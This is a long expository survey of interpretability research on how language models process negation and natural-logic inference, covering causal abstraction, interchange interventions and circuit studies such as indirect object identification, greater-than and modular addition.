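### Do the variables combine?

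To test the gate, Doan and colleagues took bases with no matching event and changed two subspaces at once. One source supplied a match, and the other supplied a relative polarity but also had no matching event, so its own answer was "cannot be determined". In Qwen, changing both subspaces produced "true" in 98.5% of the cases where the hypothesis predicted "true", and "false" in 92.3% of the cases where it predicted "false". The figures for Phi were 92.3% and 62.8%. Changing only one subspace succeeded at most 12.5% of the time.

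This is good evidence that the two subspaces interact, but a further test complicates the explanation. Doan and colleagues copied relative polarity from sources without a match into bases with one. When the source and base had the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. When they had opposite relative polarities, the answer reversed more than 99% of the time, as predicted. The base's answer therefore usually reversed regardless of the source's relative polarity.

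The subspace evidently does not carry one fixed code for relative polarity. A model may compute relative polarity only for matching events, since it is not needed otherwise, or may represent it differently when nothing matches. Both possibilities are compatible with the models' answers, but neither quite fits the formula, in which ρ_i exists for every assumption and the match only determines whether it counts.

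### Other negations and natural sentences

The subspaces learned from "did not" also worked for "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "it is not the case that" and "failed to". Relative polarity transferred from "did not" to each of the others with an IIA of at least 98.3%. "Failed to" contains no negation word, and MacCartney and Manning treated verbs of this kind separately from "not".

But any model that answers these questions correctly must reach the same decision for all six forms, so the high score could again come from that shared decision. Claim polarity is a harder test, and its IIA for "failed to" was 66.9% in Qwen and 59.9% in Phi. The models seem to encode "failed to" partly like an explicit "not".

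To test more natural sentences, Doan and colleagues found 155 groups of four examples in MNLI. The examples in each group differ in whether the premise and the hypothesis are negated. Qwen answered 80.2% of the examples correctly and Phi 54.8%. They then swapped the relative polarity subspaces from the artificial sentences at the answer token. The swaps preserved or reversed the preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84% to 95% of cases. The rate fell to between 60% and 83% when the predicted label also had to beat "cannot be determined".

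Swapping the event match changed a "true" or "false" answer to "cannot be determined" in 78% to 89% of cases, but the reverse worked in only about 65%. Doan and colleagues suggest that recognizing when two natural sentences describe the same event may be the harder part of the task. Their artificial sentences avoid this difficulty because matching events always use the same names and verb.

### Building the meaning of a negated phrase

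Models must also choose words that fit a negated description. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could raise the scores of all animals and then suppress the amphibians, or it could construct a meaning for "not an amphibian" and use it to promote words like "mammal". Removing the amphibians from the set of animals gives the same result as intersecting the animals with the non-amphibians, so the answers alone cannot show which method a model uses. The second method is closer to compositional semantics, because the negated phrase has its own meaning before it combines with the rest of the sentence.

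Six open-weight models, choosing between two candidate answers, were correct on 92% to 97% of prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of prompts with it. Adding the negation moved the model's preference toward the correct answer for at least 95% of the prompts, but often not far enough for the model to choose it.

Zhou and colleagues attribute errors on negated prompts to attention heads in the later layers, which favor words that often occur with the negated word. When they blocked these heads from attending to any tokens except the first and current ones, accuracy on these prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are the best across all starting layers, so they are somewhat optimistic.

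In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the negated word within the first few layers, and attention around layer 14 carries the result to the end of the prompt. The attention output there favors "solid" after "not gas" and "inland" after "not located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues had another language model label the ten words that each of nine layers promoted most. These included a word labeled as related to the negated phrase for more than 80% of the prompts, while the words that the layers suppressed most included one labeled as related to the original concept for just over 30%.

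Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods but rely more on construction. The percentages are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure how often a related word appears, not how much each method contributes to the answer.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, reached a different conclusion with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When models had answered a question correctly without the negation, they repeated that answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The questions are unusual, and a model might read "not" as a mistake, although Yoon and colleagues checked that the wording was grammatical and unambiguous.

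Inside Gemma 3 12B, they found attention heads that retrieve the original answer less strongly under negation, and others that support the general category, such as cities. Certain MLP neurons then promote a default answer within that category, such as "Paris". This default stays much the same whichever answer the model has to avoid. It is right most of the time, but it doesn't exclude Madrid the way a real representation of "not Madrid" would.

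The errors fit this account. Gemma changed its answer 53% of the time when its favorite answer differed from the original one, but only 34% of the time when the two matched. Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions widened the gap to 95% versus 19%, which suggests that the training mostly taught the model to rely on its favorite answers.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak suppression of the original answer. But when they strengthened suppression in cases where Gemma had repeated itself, it did so again 95% of the time. Doubling the change in the MLP neurons reduced this to 59%. Promoting an alternative therefore seems to matter more than suppression, which is closer to the view of Zhou and colleagues. The two groups still disagree about whether the alternative depends on the meaning of the negated phrase.

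A study of a smaller model shows how much such findings can depend on the test sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) identified a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small that affect its response to negation. Switching them off weakened that response on the study's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside benchmark. This reversal makes it hard to call the heads a general circuit for negation.

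A model may also represent the effect of "not" without using it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined true and false negated statements about geography in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but OLMo's answers reflected the difference only weakly, and Apertus tended to rate the false statements as more true. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements also got the negated ones backwards, because it had found a direction that encodes whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of "not".

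After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ordered the negated statements correctly in both models. Similarly, BERT on MoNLI and RoBERTa with HELP used negation or monotonicity properly only after further training. The study did not test whether the base models' answers followed the misleading direction on each statement, so it is unclear whether that direction caused the errors.

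## What linguistic theory contributed to these experiments

The studies of negation and quantifiers differ in how much linguistics they used. Doan and colleagues took natural logic only as motivation for their variables, and Kim and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 without a semantic algorithm to test it against. The Stanford group relied on the theory most heavily, and used it in five ways:

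- They took their intermediate variables and the possible values from it. In INFER, the algorithm for MoNLI, *lexrel* is either forward or reverse entailment.
- They generated and labeled data with it, as when one noun substitution gave two MoNLI examples whose labels depended on "not".
- They predicted the output of every swap, such as the change from contradiction to neutral in the example about happy bakers.
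- They used it to decide where to look. For the relation between two object noun phrases, they searched mainly above the adjectives and nouns in those phrases.
- They derived rival hypotheses from it, such as one that groups the premise's subject noun with the object noun phrases.

The variables are linguistic theory's most important contribution, because researchers can't predict the result of a swap until they have chosen a variable and listed its values. Labeling the examples took much less linguistic theory. Geiger and colleagues labeled MQNLI with a theorem prover for first-order logic, and any English speaker can tell that children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers.

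Using one theory for both the data and the hypothesis also limits what the experiments can show. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues called INFER "simply an algorithmic description of the MoNLI construction method". INFER is therefore correct for every MoNLI example. The swaps could show whether BERT works the same way as INFER, but not whether natural logic is a correct theory of English.

The theory was less helpful in deciding where in the network to look. It specifies which words a relation depends on, but a vector above any word in BERT can carry information about all the other words, so looking above those particular words was an extra assumption. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues did not compare the chosen locations with the rest of the network, so their success above an object adjective does not confirm the assumption. In 2023, the group searched only the vector for the marker at the front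 of the input and still found a subspace that passed every test for the MoNLI relation. According to the Stanford AI Lab blog post, the group also used probes and attribution methods to choose promising locations.

### An exclusive-or in three tasks

Some of these tasks required more linguistics than others. INFER is an exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first bit is 1 if the lexical relation is reverse entailment, and the second is 1 if the sentences contain "not". The label is entailment when the bits are equal and neutral when they differ.

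Relative polarity, from Doan and colleagues' 2026 study, is the product of the polarities of the assumption and the claim. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, this product becomes an exclusive-or.

The puzzle about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, has this form too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* traces this version of the puzzle to Premack's 1983 work in psychology. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can solve it with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not been shown to solve it. The Stanford group took its high-level model for this task from psychologists, who had suggested that a subject checks each pair and then compares the results.

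| Task | First bit is 1 if | Second bit is 1 if | Output if the bits agree | Output if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoNLI | the lexical relation is reverse entailment | the sentences contain "not" | entailment | neutral |
| Relative polarity | the assumption is negative | the claim is negative | the claim is true | the claim is false |
| Pairs of shapes | the first pair differs | the second pair differs | same relation | different relation |

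INFER is one of only 16 functions of two bits. Someone who had never heard of monotonicity could find the right function for MoNLI by judging four pairs of sentences, one for each combination of bits, so linguistics contributed little to INFER's form. It did contribute the choice of bits and the more general idea that "not" is one of many expressions that reverse entailment. MoNLI does not test that idea, because "not" is the only such expression in it.

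An exclusive-or also makes it hard to tell which values are intermediate, because any two of the three values determine the third. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the shape puzzle that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but an observer can work this out from the other two values. If we allow any reversible translation, this circuit counts as checking each pair and comparing the results, yet changing its value for the first pair would not affect its output. Allowing only linear translations rules this case out, because no linear map of two bits gives an exclusive-or.

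### What the full theory adds

Separating contradiction from entailment in MQNLI is also an exclusive-or problem. It depends on whether the two sentences together contain an odd or even number of negatives, which is the exclusive-or of six bits, one for each place where a negative can occur. Recognizing neutral pairs requires much more of the theory.

The table shows four of the 16 joint signatures for pairs of quantifiers. The first quantifier belongs to the premise and the second to the hypothesis. The subject noun is the same in both sentences, and each entry gives the relation between the whole sentences.

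| Relation between verb phrases | every/every | some/some | every/some | some/every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | equivalence | equivalence | forward entailment | reverse entailment |
| forward entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment | independence |
| reverse entailment | reverse entailment | reverse entailment | independence | reverse entailment |
| negation | alternation | cover | negation | negation |
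| alternation | alternation | independence | alternation | alternation |
| cover | independence | cover | cover | cover |
| independence | independence | independence | independence | independence |

All four columns are different, although neither "every" nor "some" is negative. For example, jogging entails moving, and "Every kid jogs" entails "Some kid moves", but "Some kid jogs" does not entail "Every kid moves".

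The last step of the MQNLI tree combines 16 signatures with four possible relations between the subject noun phrases and seven between the negated verb phrases. This gives 448 combinations, compared with four for INFER. A programmer could still encode this table in bits, like any finite table, but could not reduce it to a function of two bits.

A logician could derive these signatures from set theory without linguistics. Natural logic's more distinctive contribution is its phrase-by-phrase comparison, which supplies variables such as the relation between "happy baker" and "baker".

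The swaps tested little of this richer structure. The relation between object noun phrases, which had the strongest result in 2021, takes only four of the seven values and involves no quantifier. The relation between verb phrases with quantified objects is a better example of what the theory adds. The main 2021 results don't include it, and in 2022 the group trained BERT to store it.

### What the theory left open

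Natural logic treats forward entailment as a symbol and doesn't specify which numbers should represent it. Potts (2018), in *A case for deep learning in semantics*, shows why this matters with an example. In a tiny network, each word has one number for how positive it is and another for how intense it is. "Terrible" is (−1, 1) and "not" is (−0.1, 0.1). The network combines them with the same matrix it uses for every pair of words and gets (−0.85, 0.75) for "not terrible", which is less negative and less intense than "terrible".

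Potts suggests that the main effect of negation may be in the matrix instead of the vector for "not". Replacing that vector with zeros still gives (−0.84, 0.79), which supports this. A researcher who looked for negation only in the vector would miss most of its effect.

The Stanford group's main assumption about storage, that variables occupy linear subspaces, came from connectionism, the study of the mind using neural networks. Geiger and colleagues credit the idea to Smolensky's work in the 1980s. In the network that solved the shape puzzle, the group could not match the variables to sets of neurons, but rotating a hidden layer's vectors was enough to reveal them. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although researchers had found nonlinear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

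Natural logic also does not prove that a network must compute entailment by composing relations. Semanticists often defend compositionality on the grounds that people can understand new combinations of familiar words. Potts replies that interpretation could be systematic and predictable even if it also depended on the speaker, the situation and the rest of the utterance. Machine learning aims for good predictions on new data, and Potts calls compositionality "a highly restrictive strategy" for achieving this. A network can learn what to ignore, so there is little reason to withhold useful information from it.

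Compositionality is also a weak hypothesis by itself because, as Potts notes, semanticists can make almost any analysis compositional if pressed. An experiment therefore needs a specific tree and specific values at each node. Natural logic provides both, but another theory could too.

Semanticists want one rule for "not" that covers every sentence, but a network might handle different sentences in different ways. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs, which their search did not allow for. Natural logic does not predict which inputs BERT would treat alike, so they had to search for cliques of such inputs. They took the narrow range of nouns in the largest clique as a sign that it "reflects a coherent semantic space", but natural logic had not predicted which nouns it would contain.

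### The researchers and their fields

Most of the group worked in linguistics or philosophy. Geiger and colleagues presented the 2019 paper at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. It lists Karttunen, Ignacio Cases and Potts under Stanford's linguistics department and Geiger under the Symbolic Systems Program. A Stanford grant for undergraduate research paid for part of the work. Kyle Richardson, from the Allen Institute for AI, joined for the 2020 study, which appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing neural networks for language. The 2021 paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. By 2023, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* by Geiger and colleagues listed Geiger and Potts under linguistics and Icard under philosophy.

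Semantics contributed to the method as well as the hypotheses. The 2020 study credits Icard's account of programs as causal models, which began as work on conditionals. Icard presented it at the Amsterdam Colloquium, a meeting of semanticists, logicians and philosophers. The formal definition of abstraction came from research on causality outside linguistics.

In 2018, Potts warned that semantic theory would suffer if semanticists did not help shape deep-learning research. By 2021, Geiger and colleagues were recommending linguistics and cognitive science as natural sources of candidate models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) still found little overlap between causal studies in computational linguistics and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute. It suggests that mechanistic interpretability could show in much finer detail whether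 models implement rules of syntax.

### Whether theory-first hypotheses impose human categories

A researcher who starts from a theory may find its categories in a network and miss the ones the network actually uses. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* is a LessWrong post by a co-developer of RATE, a method for measuring how features of a text affect the score a model gives it. The post argues more broadly that causal analysis cannot start until someone has defined the variables, and that no formal method can check this choice. Each choice also excludes many other hypotheses from the analysis.

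The post borrows an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. Whether obesity causes death has no clear meaning until we specify how someone's weight would change and over what period. Similarly, a claim that part of a network makes it truthful depends on what counts as truthful. According to the post, causal abstraction only moves this subjective choice elsewhere. It cites Sutter and colleagues' proof that unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network, and adds that the usual restriction to linear maps is also a choice.

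Potts suggested that the trees linguists assume are "simply incorrect enough that they get in the way". Networks that read words in sequence had become more popular than tree-shaped ones, and Potts thought researchers would eagerly use trees if they consistently helped. Potts did not conclude that language lacks tree structure, and learning from data might reveal better trees.

If Potts is right, a network could group words in a way that no current theory predicts, and a test based on a standard tree would show only a partial match. The 22 rival models of 2021 only partly address this problem. Each differs from the natural logic grouping by just one or two words, so comparing them could have missed a very different arrangement.

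Others doubt that high-level explanations of complex networks are feasible. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that some may find the goal "quixotic", citing Lillicrap and Kording's 2019 paper *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They respond that their case study shows the goal is achievable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a partial match to one variable at a time, in a BERT model also trained on labeled phrases.

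A better reply is that an explanation needs human categories. The Stanford AI Lab post points out that anyone can already follow a network's computation step by step, but this does not answer questions such as whether the network treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. The post calls for a model in higher-level terms that is faithful to the details, though probably partial. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues likewise described the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. This justifies using human concepts, though it doesn't show that natural logic has the right ones.

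Researchers who avoid theory face the same problem. A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, could supply objective variables. The author answered that such methods still need assumptions about what counts as a variable, such as independence, and a way to represent the input. Researchers then judge the results by whether they look right. The post recommends describing each variable in plain language, checking many examples by hand and publishing the procedure. Natural logic meets this standard fairly well because its relations have exact definitions that anyone can apply to new sentences.

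Salhan and Voudouris go further in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that interpretability needs more linguistic theory. Without principled constraints, they say, it risks becoming a search through arbitrary mappings between networks and variables. They would allow only subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules, and they take their examples from phonology (the study of sounds) and morphology (the study of word structure). This restriction would make a false match harder to obtain, but it would also exclude any network that solves the task in a way linguists have not described.

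### A theory-first study with unexpected results

An experiment based on linguistic theory may not produce the expected result. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position. In "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the object of "ate" comes before the verb instead of after it. Linguists largely agree that such constructions have much in common. If a language model treats them alike, the mechanism it uses to process one should also work for another.

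The researchers used distributed alignment search on three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They learned a single direction in each model's vectors from some constructions, then swapped the component along that direction in other constructions. If the swap transfers the missing object, the model should predict a period after the verb instead of a word like "him".

They compared seven constructions with two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but leaves no gap. The other was the contrast between verbs that take an object and verbs that don't, which changes the expected next word in the same way without moving anything.

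In single-clause sentences, the learned directions had a significantly larger effect on the constructions left out of training than on either control, at every position tested. The effect was generally larger when the displaced phrases matched in animacy, as with "who" and "the boy". It did not seem to extend across clause boundaries.

Directions from other constructions also transferred unevenly. They worked especially well on pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the man liked was ...", while embedded questions and restrictive relative clauses showed noticeably less generalization. Such differences relate to frequency, the type of displaced phrase and the context, and Boguraev and colleagues suggest that they could motivate changes to linguistic theory. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies causal tests of syntax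 to multilingual models.

The comparison with the controls is good evidence that the Pythia models use some of the same mechanisms across these constructions. The experiments measure how much more likely the predicted word becomes relative to the original one, so a large effect may not change the word the model ranks highest. The implications for linguistics are less certain, because an effect of frequency might reflect how Pythia learns rather than how English works.

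The study partly answers the worry about human categories, because the theory's prediction could have failed and the theory did not predict the unevenness. But the seven constructions all came from those that linguists already recognize. If Pythia also treats some other set of sentences as a group, this experiment could not have found that group.

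## Why later circuit studies chose simpler hand-built tasks

Since 2022, most of the best-known circuit studies have started from a behavior instead of a theory. Researchers pick a short, predictable behavior of a language model, search for the components responsible, and work out what each one contributes. These tasks take fewer steps than MQNLI, and nobody wrote those steps down as a testable model before the search. MQNLI's data was also hand-built, using a grammar with nine slots.

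### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set an example that later circuit studies followed. It examined indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Sutter, Makelov and their colleagues later used the same task to test alignment methods.

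The prompts come from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Each name is a single token, which makes success easy to measure. Wang and colleagues subtract the model's logit for the wrong name, the raw score that it converts into a probability, from its logit for the right one. Across 100,000 prompts the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

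To find the circuit, they introduced path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a similar prompt that has three unrelated names, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct route from that head to the final scores. If the logit difference falls, that path matters. They worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Role in the example |
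|---|---|
| name mover | attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| negative name mover | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| S-inhibition | reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| duplicate token | detects that the second "John" repeats an earlier word |
| induction | detects the same repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| previous token | copies information about "John" to the next word, for the induction heads |
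| backup name mover | takes over if the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues summarize the computation in three steps: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Their paper lists these steps before it describes the circuit, but the search for the circuit did not depend on them. The Stanford group started with an algorithm, INFER, which predicted the result of every swap before anyone had looked inside BERT, so the results could have shown it was wrong. An algorithm that summarizes heads already found needs further experiments to test it.

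One of these experiments is close to an interchange intervention. The duplicate token and induction heads might pass on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Using different names in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on a pointer to the first "John", a detail the three-step algorithm leaves out.

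### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original difference. This measure, called faithfulness, is not comparable to IIA because it compares average scores instead of individual predictions.

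High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. Yet disabling all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which shows that the backup heads matter.

A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The two behaved alike when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one whole kind at a time. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging set of heads, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. GPT-2 must therefore have other ways of doing the task that the circuit does not include. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, although GPT-2 could not do the task with every MLP after the first layer disabled.

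### Greater-than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied path patching to arithmetic. Their prompts follow the template "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 possible nouns in place of "war". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They subtracted the total probability of invalid years from that of valid years, and the difference averaged 81.7%.

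In the circuit, attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit's paths received the real start year, the measure was 72.7%, about 89% of its original value. When those paths received the year "01" and the rest of the model received the real year, it fell to −36.6%.

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts. For the first three in the table, they also measured how much of GPT-2's performance the original circuit recovered on its own.

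| Prompt | Correct continuation | GPT-2's continuation | Recovered by the circuit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | above 32 | above 32 | 98.8 |
| The price of that gem ranges from $1732 to $17 | above 32 | above 32 | 88.9 |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | above 32 | above 32 | 67.8 |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | below 32 | above 32 | |
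| 1732 is smaller than 17 | above 32 | 32 | |

In the fourth prompt, "ended" and "started" are swapped, which reverses the comparison. GPT-2 used the same circuit and gave the wrong answer, much as BERT ignored "not" in MoNLI before fine-tuning. In the last prompt, the circuit would have given the right answer, but GPT-2 relied on other components. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorization and a general ability to compare numbers.

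### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 if the sum exceeds 112. For example, 60 + 60 is 7. There are only 12,769 possible inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest.

The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, it scores each possible answer *c* by adding up terms of the form

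cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. A single value of *k* would not separate the answers well. For 60 + 60, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 when *k* is 14, almost as much as the correct answer 7. But it scores −0.990 when *k* is 35, and its total over the five terms is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer, if all the terms have equal weight.

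This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. This result is the best argument for searching before theorizing, because few theories of arithmetic would have suggested cosines, and a researcher who started from a standard addition procedure would probably have missed how the network works.

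Nanda and colleagues also chose modular addition for a reason unrelated to its simplicity. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to generalize, and small networks reliably do this on modular addition. In their experiment, generalization began after about 10,000 passes through the data.

### The Stanford group also simplified

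The researchers who had tested natural logic also turned to simpler tasks. Their 2023 search for subspaces began with hierarchical equality, the puzzle about two pairs of shapes, and gave a cleaner result there than on MoNLI.

Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. The prompt contains a price and two limits, such as $2.00 and $4.00, and Alpaca must answer "yes" only if the price lies between them. The best high-level model has two true-or-false variables: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. If the price is $5.00, the answer is "no", but replacing the second variable with its value from another prompt, where the price is below the upper limit, should change the answer to "yes". Rival models based on the price's distance from the middle of the range, or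 on which range the prompt gives, fit much worse.

This price-tagging task is a compromise between the two approaches. Wu and colleagues wrote the algorithms before the search, as in the work on natural logic, but each algorithm has only one or two variables and needs no linguistic theory. Alpaca was also trained to follow instructions in general, not to do this task, while BERT was trained on millions of labeled phrases from MQNLI.

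### Reasons for the turn

Wang and colleagues said they chose indirect object identification (IOI) because it is "linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". They also wanted evidence that a real language model can be understood mechanistically, which favors a task where success is likely.

All five IOI authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood also asked the public for more tasks in a post called *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*. The post lists three criteria: the behavior should occur in ordinary training text, follow a simple rule, and be within the ability of GPT-2 small. Ideally, a short Python function could apply the rule, as with completing the acronym for "Big Government Agency". The post doesn't mention NLI, but NLI seems to fit the first criterion poorly, because web pages seldom contain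 pairs of sentences labeled with their logical relation.

The third criterion was probably decisive at first. The post calls GPT-2 small "frankly not that good at most things", and Hanna and colleagues say they made a simple task because small models are less capable. The Stanford group avoided this problem by fine-tuning BERT. The circuit researchers could have fine-tuned GPT-2 too, but they wanted to explain what a model had learned from ordinary text. Tan and Blanco found that even much newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters do no better than chance on MoNLI's negated examples without fine-tuning. By 2026, though, Qwen3-8B could handle simple inferences with negation, so limited ability does not explain why researchers kept choosing simple tasks.

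*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing IOI: the right answer is a single token, which makes it easy to measure, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work had already identified the circuit. Ease of measurement matters less than it may seem, since an NLI label can also be a single token, as in the 2026 study by Doan and colleagues. MQNLI's templates also vary in controlled ways. The third reason tends to reinforce itself, because each new study of IOI makes the task more useful for comparing methods, even for researchers with no interest in indirect objects.

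Simple tasks also make it easier to check a method. In 2026, Li and colleagues called their small logic problem a "clean testbed" for determining which computation a network uses. A failed search on such a task suggests a problem with the method, but if a search for natural logic fails, the method may be at fault, the researchers may have looked in the wrong place, or the network may compute something else.

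Li and colleagues write that intermediate IIA scores are "especially hard to interpret". A score near 100% supports a hypothesis and a score near chance counts against the proposed location, but a score in between needs further investigation. Most of the natural logic results were in between. This probably discouraged similar studies, although none of these papers says so.

Computing requirements are a weaker explanation for the choice of simpler tasks. Testing every pair of 1,000 examples took about a week for MQNLI in 2021, mainly because of the number of pairs rather than the linguistic task. Random samples of pairs would have required much less computation. Path patching tests each head on a sample of prompts and averages the results, though Hanna and colleagues still cut their search to 490 examples "for computational reasons".

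The researchers also came from different communities. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how a community formed around "mechanistic" interpretability, separate from an older one in natural language processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar history. Between 2016 and 2019, the older community produced many studies of the linguistic information inside networks, mostly using probes. The idea of circuits came from research on vision models, where researchers had no theory comparable to semantics to start from.

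The circuit researchers knew the Stanford group's methods and adopted something similar, but they did not adopt its theory. Wang and colleagues cite the group's 2021 paper in their introduction, and Hanna and colleagues compare path patching to interchange interventions. Hanna worked at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation but did the greater-than study through a Redwood training program, which suggests that the program a researcher joined could matter more than the field they came from.

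Researchers probably chose simple hand-built tasks in 2022 and 2023 because their models were limited and they wanted complete explanations. After that, they had better models, but precedent seems to have mattered more because they still needed results they could compare with earlier ones.

### Linguistics after 2022

This research continued to draw on linguistics, but its focus shifted from semantics to syntax. In 2024, Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts published CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks for comparing intervention methods. It uses pairs of sentences that differ minimally, for example in whether the subject is singular or plural, and tests whether an intervention changes the model's predicted next word accordingly. Distributed alignment search did best on the Pythia models they tested.

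One phenomenon in CausalGym is closely related to natural logic. Words like "any" and "ever" are acceptable in "No kid has ever danced" but not in "Some kid has ever danced". A long-standing semantic theory holds that such words need a downward monotone context. CausalGym tests whether an intervention can make these words more or less likely, but not whether the model uses monotonicity to draw inferences. A model could pass by learning which words tend to occur together.

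Boguraev and colleagues' 2025 study of filler-gap constructions continued this work with hypotheses from syntax. Kim and colleagues' study of syllogisms and Doan and colleagues' study of negation were closer to semantics, but neither tested monotonicity.

IOI is also linguistic, at least in its subject, but the three-step algorithm only compares names. It does not use the meaning of "gave" or the grammatical roles of subject and object. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, nevertheless describes IOI as a task that requires logical reasoning.

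*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, a major 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, shows which tasks had become standard. It compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and science questions from school exams. A second part, on finding variables, also includes facts about entities such as cities. None of the tasks is about entailment between sentences. Geiger had led the earlier work on natural logic and Wiegreffe also co-wrote the benchmark, so by then the choice of tasks no longer followed the division between communities.

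### Beyond the template

A simple rule that works on the template may fail on other sentences. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so a rule that removes repeated names has none left to output. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

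This result supports the circuit, which implies this weakness. But the explanation is incomplete, since GPT-2 still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues had also described the task as choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause. That rule gives the right answer here, and it always agrees with the other rule on the original templates.

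INFER also fits only the data it was written for, but it belongs to a theory that predicts what should happen with "no", "without" and "every". Those predictions help researchers choose new sentences to test, which the rule about repeated names does not.

Findings from small networks may not carry over to larger models either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. It does not rotate around a circle, as the network that Nanda and colleagues studied does, even though it represents the months in one.

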